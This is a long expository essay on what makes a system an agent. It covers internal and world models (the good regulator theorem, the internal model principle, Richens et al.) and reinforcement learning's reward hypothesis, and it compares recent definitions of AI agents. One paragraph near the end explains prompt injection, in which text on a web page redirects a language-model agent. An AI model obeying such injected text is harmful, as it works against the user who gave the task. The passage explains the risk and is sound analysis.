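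Researchers who study movement use a narrower concept, the *forward model*, which uses a copy of a motor command to predict the sensations the movement will cause. Feedback from the eyes and limbs arrives too late to guide very fast movements, so a prediction helps. The prediction may also explain why people can't tickle themselves. In 1999 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues had volunteers stroke their own palms through a robot. The strokes felt more ticklish when the robot delayed them by a fraction of a second, so that the touch no longer matched the prediction.

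These findings suggest that people and rats have models, but not that every agent needs one. Researchers have also come to use the word "model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among the things AI researchers call world models. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), it is unclear whether cognitive scientists and control engineers mean the same kind of mathematical object by "internal model".

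### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that models are necessary is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. They concluded that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

Their set-up has three variables. $Y$ is the state of the system being regulated, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. $A$ is the regulator's action, and $Z = f(A, Y)$ is the outcome, which depends on both. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The bird's path and the wind vary, so the hunter has to adjust for both to hit every time.

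Conant and Ashby start from a set of good outcomes, but their proof uses a different measure of success. In the proof, a regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome $Z$ as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy of $Z$. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the same quantity, with its sign reversed, to measure viability.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's condition:

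$$A = m(Y)$$

They call such a regulator a model of the system because the mapping $m$ translates each condition of the system into an action.

The proof uses one fact about entropy. Making a likelier outcome likelier still, at the expense of a less likely one, always lowers it. Suppose the weather is freezing, cool or mild with equal probability, and that on cool and mild days the regulator always brings a room to 20 degrees. On freezing days it tosses a coin between full heat, which gives 20 degrees, and half heat, which gives 15. The room is then at 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and at 15 with probability 1/6, for an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Choosing full heat on every freezing day brings the entropy down to zero. (The probabilities come from *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, which has unlabelled states in place of weather.)

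So an optimal regulator never randomises between actions that have different outcomes. It could still randomise between actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as needless complexity. Without it, the regulator takes exactly one action in each condition, and the mapping $m$ assigns that action to the condition.

The proof is sound, but it supports a much weaker claim than the title makes. As Conant and Ashby acknowledge, it leaves out optimal regulators that are more complex than they need to be. It also sets a very low standard for a model. If one fixed heater setting works in all weather, a regulator that never changes the setting counts as a "model" of the weather, because a constant function is still a function. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so a regulator that just copies its input can qualify too. John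 Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics.

Low entropy isn't the same as success, either. A thermostat that reliably heats the living room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit counts as an excellent regulator by this measure. An ordinary thermostat does worse, because it reacts only after the temperature has drifted. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it primitive. A cow's brain has an error-controlled centre that responds when its blood cools, but sensors in its skin usually detect the cold air first, so the cow generates heat before its blood temperature falls.

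Wentworth repairs the theorem by giving the regulator a memory. The regulator receives some data, stores part of it, and only later learns which decision it faces. Someone who looks at the morning sky, for example, may later have to decide whether to take an umbrella, hang out the washing or water the garden. Wentworth then makes three demands:

- The regulator always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
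- It stores as little information as it can while doing so.
- The possible decisions are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities for the system's condition call for different actions in at least one of them.

Under these conditions, the memory must encode exactly the probabilities that the data support, which deserves the name "model" much more than a fixed function does. No animal meets these strict conditions exactly, but the result shows that not knowing in advance what one will need a model for is a good reason to have one. Tolman's rats were in roughly this position.

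Most of these results concern only behaviour. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the entropy version to regulators that see only part of the system. The paper stresses that the theorem relates a regulator's inputs to its outputs but does not reveal the structure between them. A good regulator behaves *as if* it first calculated the probabilities and then acted on them, but a printed table of inputs and actions could produce the same behaviour.

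### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a related result in control engineering for linear systems. The online explainer *The internal model principle* gives the result's usual form, that a feedback regulator must incorporate "a dynamic model of its environment".

For example, suppose a car on cruise control climbs a long, steady slope, and the controller adds throttle in proportion to how far the speed has dropped. The car will settle slightly below the set speed, because with no error there would be no extra throttle. The standard remedy is to add an integrator, which sums past errors. Once the car is back at the set speed, the sum stops changing and keeps supplying the extra throttle the slope requires. The slope is a constant disturbance, and the integrator can produce a constant signal without further input. Similarly, to cancel a regular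 oscillation completely, a controller needs a part that can oscillate at the same frequency. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that the receptor tags in *E. coli* also act as an integrator, which returns the cell's tumbling rate to normal after a uniform rise in nutrients.

Baltieri and colleagues restate the principle for systems of any kind that change in discrete steps. For systems without inputs, $M$ is a model of $X$ if some map $\mu$ sends the states of $X$ onto the states of $M$ in such a way that

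$$\mu(\text{next}_X(x)) = \text{next}_M(\mu(x))$$

A clock with a twelve-hour dial is a model of the 24-hour day in this sense. Advancing the time by an hour and then finding its position on the dial gives the same result as finding the position first and then advancing the hand by an hour. The dial does not distinguish morning from afternoon, but it otherwise tracks the time of day.

The principle needs four assumptions:

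- An environment produces disturbances and nothing influences it, while a controller observes and acts on the "plant", the thing under control.
- From any starting point, the whole arrangement eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller runs on its own, without responding to the plant.
- In the long run, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole arrangement.

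Baltieri and colleagues need the last assumption to prove that the controller is a model of its environment. Without it, they can prove only that the controller models the whole arrangement, including itself. They find this assumption hard to justify in practice, and they also point out that many working controllers violate the third. A controller that has to keep a noisy quantity within a margin, such as a household thermostat, must keep reacting for as long as it runs.

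A reader of *The internal model principle* objected that the theorem appears to assume its conclusion. The author mostly agreed, but replied that the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions. The principle is therefore useful to engineers who build such controllers, but it is a poor basis for a claim about all agents.

### Machines that manage without an evident model

Meanwhile, other researchers were designing agents that seemed to have no model. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles in *Vehicles* (1984). One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each back wheel. If each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, a lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the vehicle turns away. An onlooker might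 describe the first vehicle as aggressive and the second as timid, although only two wires connect the sensors to the motors in each.

In 2003, Randall Beer studied a more demanding case, a simulated agent that moved from side to side beneath falling objects. Artificial evolution had shaped its small neural network to catch circles and avoid diamonds. The agent told the two shapes apart by scanning back and forth. Beer traced this ability to the whole loop of network, body and falling object, rather than to a network state that stood for "circle" or "diamond".

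The roboticist Rodney Brooks generalized from such results in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), arguing that the world is its own best model because a robot can look again instead of remembering what it saw.

These examples refute the claim that anything that performs a task must contain an *evident* model. They are less damaging to Craik, because both systems perform a single task in the surroundings that their design suits, where looking ahead is least useful. Braitenberg's vehicle could not work out a detour if a wall stood between it and the lamp, and Beer's agent would have to be evolved again if its task were reversed so that it should catch diamonds.

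### Reading beliefs off a thermostat

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept the counterexamples but prove that every good regulator has a model under a different definition. They define a system as having a model if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about its environment.

They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The agent has a set $X$ of internal states. A function $r: X \to A$ gives the action it takes in each state, and a function $u: X \times S \to X$ gives its next state from its present state and a sensor reading. The environment has a set $Y$ of states and a function $e: Y \times A \to Y \times S$, which takes its present state and the agent's action and returns a new state and a sensor reading. One step of the coupled system is

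$$(x, y) \mapsto (u(x, s),\, y'), \qquad \text{where } (y', s) = e(y, r(x))$$

So the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the agent changes in response.

The *good set* $G$ contains the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. Because $G$ can constrain the states of either, it can describe a thermostat that regulates a room or an animal that regulates its own temperature. A *regulating set* $R$ is a non-empty subset of $G$ that the coupled system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

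An observer can now read beliefs off the agent's states. In state $x$, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that $R$ pairs with $x$:

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

To deserve the name, beliefs have to change sensibly. Someone who knows that the environment is in one of the states in $B$, takes action $a$ and then gets reading $s$ can conclude that it is now in one of the states in

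$$\text{update}(B, a, s) = \{\, y' : (y', s) = e(y, a) \text{ for some } y \in B \,\}$$

Virgo and colleagues call the map $\psi$ consistent if the agent's next belief always includes everything in this set, so that it never rules out anything the evidence leaves open. The belief may include more, because a reasoner is allowed to forget. The observer derives a norm in the same way, using the set $\phi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in G \,\}$, which contains the environment states that satisfy the agent's goal when the agent is in state $x$.

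The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with good set $G$ and regulating set $R$, if and only if three conditions hold:

- $\psi$ is consistent.
- $\psi(x) \subseteq \phi(x)$ for every $x$, so the agent always believes that its goal is satisfied.
- $\psi(x)$ is non-empty for at least one $x$.

The proof is short because these are the three requirements on $R$ written in different notation. A set that the system never leaves corresponds to consistent beliefs, a set inside $G$ to beliefs inside the norm, and a non-empty set to at least one non-empty belief.

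A simple thermostat shows how this works. The temperature is a whole number of degrees, and at each step it rises by one if the heater is on and falls by one if the heater is off. The sensor then reads "cold" below 20 degrees and "warm" at 20 or above. A cold reading turns the switch on, and a warm reading turns it off. The good set contains every combination in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees.

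| Switch | Room | One step later | In the largest regulating set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | Off, 20 | Yes |
| On | 20 | Off, 21 | Yes |
| On | 21 | Off, 22 | No, the room is too hot |
| Off | 19 | On, 18 | No, the room is too cold |
| Off | 20 | On, 19 | Yes |
| Off | 21 | Off, 20 | Yes |

The four combinations marked "yes" lead only to one another, so they form a regulating set. The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the switch is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

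These beliefs update correctly, but they can be vaguer than the evidence allows. Suppose the switch is off, so the room must cool to 19 or 20. If the sensor reads cold, only 19 is possible. The switch goes on, and the new belief is 19 or 20, which includes the right answer but loses the information that ruled out 20.

The beliefs also depend on the observer. The two combinations "on, 19" and "off, 20" lead to each other, so they form a smaller regulating set. An observer who picks that set will say that the thermostat always knows the exact temperature, even though the machine and the room haven't changed.

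Now suppose the switch has rusted in the off position, and the thermostat hangs in a cellar where the temperature goes from 19 to 20 to 21 and back to 19 whatever anyone does. The thermostat has only one state. All three temperatures belong to the regulating set, so the belief attributed to the thermostat is always that the cellar is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. By the definition it is a good regulator with a model, although a trivial one because the belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as their example of this trivial case and, at the other extreme, a detective whose beliefs change in complicated ways as clues come in. Braitenberg's vehicle falls in between. Written as one of these machines, it needs a state for its latest light readings. An observer could interpret that state as a belief about where the lamp is, but the vehicle loses the belief as soon as the next reading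 arrives.

The theorem explains why both sides of the argument seemed right. It can't serve as a definition of agency, though, because a doorstop would qualify. Agents might differ from doorstops in how far their models are from trivial, but Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of that. They also acknowledge that the observer has to choose the agent's boundary, its goal and the way it achieves the goal. Most importantly, the observer supplies the knowledge. The fact that the heater warms the room by one degree per step is in the function $e$, which the observer wrote down, and not in the two-position switch.

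### Recovering a model from a competent agent

A more demanding approach is to recover the facts about the environment from the agent's behaviour alone. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that this is possible for agents that cope with a wide enough range of changes to their environment.

Suppose a harbour master cancels sailings when a barometer reads low. The correlation between low readings and storms doesn't show which causes which. If somebody jams the barometer at "low", a good harbour master who knows this will ignore it, but will cancel more readily if storms become more common. Richens and Everitt can work out both the causal graph and the probabilities by asking for decisions under many such changes and finding the points at which the best decision changes. If the agent is optimal, the result is exact for almost all environments. If the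 agent falls short of the best expected utility by a small amount $\delta$, the errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missed.

The theorem requires that the best decision depends on the environment and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment that determines its utility. The harbour master meets the second condition because cancelling a sailing has no effect on the weather. A robot or a chess player doesn't meet it, because each move changes the situation it faces next.

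Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) cover that case in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions. The probabilities $P(y' \mid y, a)$ of moving from state $y$ to $y'$ after action $a$ are fixed, and a world model is an approximation of them. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an extra input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible.

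Richens and colleagues recover a probability by offering the agent a bet. For example, a robot might face a sticky lift button that works with probability 0.7. The robot must press the button ten times and bet on whether it will work at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. Its first action commits it to one side of the bet. With $k = 6$, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a probability of about 0.65. With $k = 7$, "at most 7" is better, at about 0.62. An optimal robot therefore switches sides at $k = 7$, and an observer can infer from this that the button works about seven times in ten, without looking inside the robot or testing the button.

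For an imperfect agent, the switch is less precise. The error in the recovered probability $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$\left| \hat{P} - P \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.097 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.0097 for goals of up to 5,001 steps, so longer goals require a more accurate model. For any fixed $\delta$ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if its success rate on long enough goals stays at a fixed fraction of the best possible rate.

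Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

But they also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its policy can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. The agent needs only the best action for each goal, not the likelihood that each action will work. This fits the embodied counterexamples, since Braitenberg's vehicle never looks more than one step ahead.

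*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the whole state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. For deterministic agents that see the whole state, the proof also requires far fewer goals, since choices between two sequences are enough. The error then shrinks faster, roughly as $\log n / n$.

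Under the extension, an agent must encode the true probabilities even if every state looks the same to it, because the goals refer to the hidden states. Such an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent no longer needs to know the underlying world. He adds that the result might also fail if goals carried a penalty for taking too long, since his optimal agent moves mostly at random after the first choice. The theorem therefore depends heavily on which goals one expects an agent to handle.

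### Part of agency or a result of competence?

These theorems apply only to agents that accept a huge range of goals and do well at them, so they don't show that agents in general have world models. A bacterium can't take instructions to visit one patch of sugar ten times, and a frozen chess network can't take instructions to lose in exactly thirty moves, so neither has to contain a world model in this sense. A language model with tools comes closer to meeting the theorems' conditions because it accepts goals in words, but its environment is neither fully visible nor finite in any practical sense.

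Having a model isn't enough for agency either. A weather-forecasting program may have an excellent model of the atmosphere, but it has no goals and takes no actions, and a better model wouldn't change that.

On this evidence, Richens and colleagues are right to suggest starting from competence, which researchers can measure, and deriving the internal model from it. Theories such as active inference, which treats agents as systems that act to confirm their own predictions, instead assume a model from the start. In the approach Richens and colleagues suggest, a model is a consequence of one kind of agency, the flexible kind that can take on new long-term goals.

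A defender of the original view can reply that Craik's organism uses its model to choose, which requires more than having the information. Richens and colleagues agree that their theorem, which shows that the policy encodes the probabilities, doesn't establish that the agent consults them or plans with them.

Evidence that a system uses an internal model has to come from inside the system. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on records of the board game Othello and found that its internal activity encoded the positions of the pieces. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Richens and colleagues caution that such tests can become circular, because expecting an agent to adapt correctly to every altered representation comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. Even so, altering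 a representation directly tests whether the system uses it.

The choice between the two views matters most for systems that behave identically. A program that plans each move with a model and a table that lists the same moves have the same policy, so the procedure of Richens and colleagues recovers the same world model from both. A definition based on competence must treat them alike, while one based on using a model would count only the planner as an agent. Applying the second definition would require inspecting how each system works internally.

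## Reinforcement learning: agents as learners that maximise reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that chooses actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward over time. Well-known examples are programs that learned to play backgammon, Go and Atari games this way. The definition is easy to apply because the system's designers decide beforehand what counts as the agent and its environment, and what earns reward. For the same reason, it is little help in deciding whether something for which nobody has made these choices, such as a bacterium, is an agent.

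### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe the problem facing the agent as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and three further ingredients:

- The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
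- The discount factor $\gamma$, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed.

"Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so it doesn't matter how the system got there. The agent's task is to maximise the expected *discounted return*, where $r_1$ is the first reward, $r_2$ the second, and so on:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

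The *value* of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return to expect from starting in that state and following the policy.

For example, suppose a program runs a saw whose blade is either sharp or blunt. It can cut or sharpen.

| Blade | Action | Reward | Blade afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Cut | 10 | Blunt |
| Sharp | Sharpen | −2 | Sharp |
| Blunt | Cut | 1 | Blunt |
| Blunt | Sharpen | −2 | Sharp |

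Let $\gamma = 0.5$. A program that always cuts earns 1 per step once the blade is blunt, so $V(\text{blunt}) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ and $V(\text{sharp}) = 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 11$. A program that sharpens whenever the blade is blunt has values that depend on each other:

$$V(\text{sharp}) = 10 + 0.5\,V(\text{blunt}), \qquad V(\text{blunt}) = -2 + 0.5\,V(\text{sharp})$$

The solution is 12 for a sharp blade and 4 for a blunt one, so sharpening is the better policy from either state. With $\gamma = 0.2$, always cutting is better because it gives values of 10.25 and 1.25, while sharpening gives 10 and 0. The designer therefore chooses part of the goal by picking $\gamma$.

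The values of the best policy satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which sets the value of each state equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

When the blade is blunt and $\gamma = 0.5$, cutting scores $1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$ and sharpening scores $-2 + 0.5 \times 12 = 4$.

### An agent by position

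In this description, the agent is whatever receives the states and rewards and sends back the actions. It could be a learning program, a fixed rule, a person watching the blade on a screen, or a coin toss. A thermostat could also be the agent if somebody wrote down a reward for keeping the room at 20 degrees. Requiring the agent to maximise reward doesn't rule out much either. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, point out that a Bellman equation can be satisfied in many trivial ways. If every reward is zero, for instance, every policy is optimal, including choosing actions by coin toss.

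The designer settles the questions that a definition of agency would have to answer. An engineer at the sawmill can count the saw's motor as part of the agent or part of the environment, though Abel and colleagues note that moving this boundary can change which policy is best. The designer also supplies the goal. According to the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the method relies on the user to define a reward function that encourages the desired behaviour. A Markov decision process comes with its states, actions and rewards already labelled, so the theory doesn't need a way to identify agents in the world.

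Some researchers in the field consider this a serious gap. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, complain of an "environment spotlight", because the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process and its variants, but no standard model of an agent. A particular learning algorithm can't serve as that model, because it is only one procedure an agent might follow. They argue that without a standard model of an agent, researchers struggle even to define the difference between agents that use a model of the environment and agents that don't.

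Second, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan criticise the habit of treating learning as the search for a solution. Every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and never needs to change, so a learner that finds one can stop learning. The sawmill program can stop once it reliably sharpens blunt blades. They would like the field to study agents that never stop adapting as well. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes up this proposal but argues that "adaptation" needs the support of evolutionary theory, which Abel and his colleagues hardly use.

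An engineer can work without a model of an agent because she knows which program she wrote. The lack of such a model matters more to anyone who hopes, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do, that reinforcement learning could become the general science of agents.

### Can a reward express every goal?

That hope also depends on their third "dogma", the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, put forward in 2004. The hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives over time. If this is right, a theory of reward maximisers would cover the pursuit of any goal.

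Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it is right. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. A reward function captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preferences do. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

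- *Completeness*: given any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third option C doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
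- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed number from 0 to 1.

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility function over whole histories. That isn't enough for a Markov reward, which can depend only on the latest step. The fifth axiom closes the gap. If $t$ is a step and $h$ the history that follows it, all five together give

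$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

So the utility of a history is the usual discounted sum of rewards, one for each step, except that the discount may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary goals, such as variety in meals. Someone with this goal prefers rice tomorrow if she has pasta today, and pasta tomorrow if she has rice today. Her first meal therefore reverses her ranking of the options for the second, but multiplying a difference by a number from 0 to 1 can only shrink or eliminate it, not reverse it.

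Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks with this problem. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learner, Bob, using only a reward function. Alice may specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of events. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express in some environments.

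The smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state. Suppose Bob is a robot guide who alternates between two museum rooms and can speak English or French. Alice wants one room in English and the other in French, and doesn't mind which is which. Let $e_1$ and $f_1$ be the rewards for English and French in the first room, and $e_2$ and $f_2$ those in the second. One round of the rooms is then worth:

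| Policy | Return per round | Acceptable to Alice? |
|---|---|---|
| English, then French | $e_1 + \gamma f_2$ | Yes |
| French, then English | $f_1 + \gamma e_2$ | Yes |
| English in both | $e_1 + \gamma e_2$ | No |
| French in both | $f_1 + \gamma f_2$ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $e_1 + f_1 + \gamma(e_2 + f_2)$, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. So whatever numbers Alice picks, at least one acceptable policy does no better than one of the unacceptable ones. For similar reasons, if the state of a robot on a grid is just its position, no Markov reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction when any direction is allowed.

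Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, each defining a task, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the tasks. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if there is one and reports failure if there isn't. But the designer has to know which environment the agent will act in, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

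The museum problem is easy to solve if the guide's state includes the last language spoken, because Alice can then reward every switch. Bowling and colleagues attribute the original difficulty to a violation of the fifth axiom, which richer states often fix. Another solution is to give Bob several reward numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some reward of this kind can pick out that set, though Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra power requires giving up at least one axiom.

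Violations of the other axioms are harder to repair. Suppose the sawmill wants as much income as possible while averaging no more than one noise complaint a day. Plan A brings in 5 a day with one complaint, and plan B brings in 9 with two, so the mill has to choose A. Now suppose the mill flips a coin each day to decide whether to follow the plan or close, with no income and no complaints on days it closes. A then averages 2.5 with half a complaint and B averages 4.5 with one complaint, so B becomes the better choice, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints on averages can also violate continuity.

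A more philosophical objection to completeness is that some goods may not be comparable. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. If some goods really can't be compared, a goal that involves them has no reward function. The axiom is about preferences, and a forced choice doesn't show that the agent had one, so a defender can't answer the objection just by saying that an agent which has to act will choose one or the other.

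So the hypothesis holds for a precisely defined class of goals, though it is still disputed whether anything outside that class should be called a goal. The theorem is much less useful for identifying agents, because it starts from preferences and applies whether they belong to the learner or to its designer. Observing a system's behaviour is also not enough to identify its reward, since any behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero.

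### When a reinforcement learner is an agent

The philosopher Patrick Butlin has tried to identify which features of reinforcement learning might produce agents. The field's use of the word "agent" is little evidence that its systems are agents. The forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that researchers were calling policies "agents" by 1995, well before the deep neural networks that now implement them.

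*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) begins with Fred Dretske's theory that action requires learning. For example, a bird that tries red pellets and finds them tasty learns to peck at them. A state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets comes to cause pecking because of that correlation. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions. Training adjusts the network until the internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas causes the output "panda". Yet AlexNet only labels pictures and doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

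On Butlin's account, AlexNet is not sensitive to what its outputs lead to. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, whereas a reinforcement learner's actions affect its next input, and it has to learn to exploit that effect. Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to *instrumental value*. To be sensitive in this way, the process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function must be to improve some form of feedback over a whole episode.

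Q-learning, the method behind a well-known Atari-playing program called DQN, shows how this can work. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it nudges the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $s'$ is the new state and $a'$ the action that looks best there. Suppose the sawmill program already values cutting with a sharp blade at 10 and has no opinion yet about sharpening a blunt one, so that estimate is 0. It tries sharpening and gets a reward of −2. The correction is $-2 + 0.5 \times 10 - 0 = 3$, so its estimate for sharpening goes *up*, even though the immediate reward was negative. It comes to sharpen because of what sharpening makes possible.

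Butlin applies the proposal to a range of systems:

| System | Does it learn? | Is the learning sensitive to later effects? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program choosing among slot machines that never change | Yes | No, its choices don't alter its situation | Generally no |
| Planner with a model its programmer supplied | No | It looks ahead but doesn't learn | Generally no |
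| Network trained to copy a reinforcement learner's moves | Yes | No, it only matches given answers | No |
| Language model trained only to predict the next word | Yes | No | No |

The copy can behave exactly like DQN, so a definition of agency based on competence would have to treat the two alike. A definition based on internal models might do the same, since DQN needn't plan with one. Butlin distinguishes them by their history, because DQN acquired its moves because of their effects, while the copy acquired them because they matched the training data. He therefore still counts a trained system as an agent when it can no longer learn.

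The planner is a harder case. A chess program with hand-written rules may look twenty moves ahead and sacrifice a piece for a later advantage, which is clearly instrumental behaviour. Butlin excludes it because a planner has little independence from its programmer. Räz (2016) defends this exclusion most fully in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*. He argues that agency requires control, and that a system comes to own the mechanism behind its behaviour only by learning. His example is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker, who shows an arrow before each move. The program starts with no connection between arrows and directions and learns one from reward, so that part of the mechanism belongs to the program rather than its designers.

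But the designers kept control of the reward, and therefore of the goal, so learning transfers control over the means more clearly than control over the end. It is also hard to see why a planner that works out a surprising sacrifice should have less control over the move than a learner that finds the same sacrifice by trial and error. Learning seems to be one good route to agency rather than a requirement for it. Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), gives more weight to looking ahead. It argues that reinforcement learners which search forward through a model of the environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

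### Goals that arrive as instructions

In the sawmill example, the designer sets the goal by fixing the reward function before learning starts. Most of what people now call AI agents are language models with tools, which get their goal as a sentence, such as "find me a cheap flight to Oslo", when someone wants the task done. Developers may have used rewards to train such an agent to follow instructions, but it can search for the flight without receiving any reward.

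In the terms of a Markov decision process, a user's instruction to a language-model agent is just another observation. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), the computer scientist Ian Foster describes how the model interprets its user's instructions and the contents of a web page with the same machinery, so a page with the right text on it can redirect the agent, a type of attack called *prompt injection*. A reinforcement learner's reward normally comes through a separate channel, but with a language-model agent, someone has to decide which observations may change the goal.

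Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing and acting, which fits a travel-booking model and a thermostat equally well. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two with more recent definitions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science and replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with four scales. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction or control, *efficacy* is how far a system can affect the world, *goal complexity* is how demanding its goals are, and *generality* is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. They adapted the autonomy scale from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At its lowest level, a system can do only what its principal (the person it works for) dictates. On these scales, a thermostat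 is quite autonomous but has one simple goal in one narrow domain, while a language model with tools may be far more general but still ask permission at every step.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want profiles like these to help regulators decide how much oversight a system needs, and the profiles are useful for that. But they don't settle what agency is, because measuring how complex a system's goal is assumes that it has one, and people dispute whether a rock or a thermostat does.

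Foster gives a stricter definition of an agent, with four components, $(G, \Pi, M, E)$: a goal, a policy generator, a memory that lasts from one interaction to the next, and an interface to the environment. The generator is the important component, because an ordinary program follows a policy that somebody set in advance, whereas an agent works out a course of action after it receives the goal. The definition excludes a language model without memory, a robot on a preset path, and a Kubernetes operator, which is a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a specified condition by applying fixed corrections. It should also exclude a thermostat, which applies fixed corrections to temperature.

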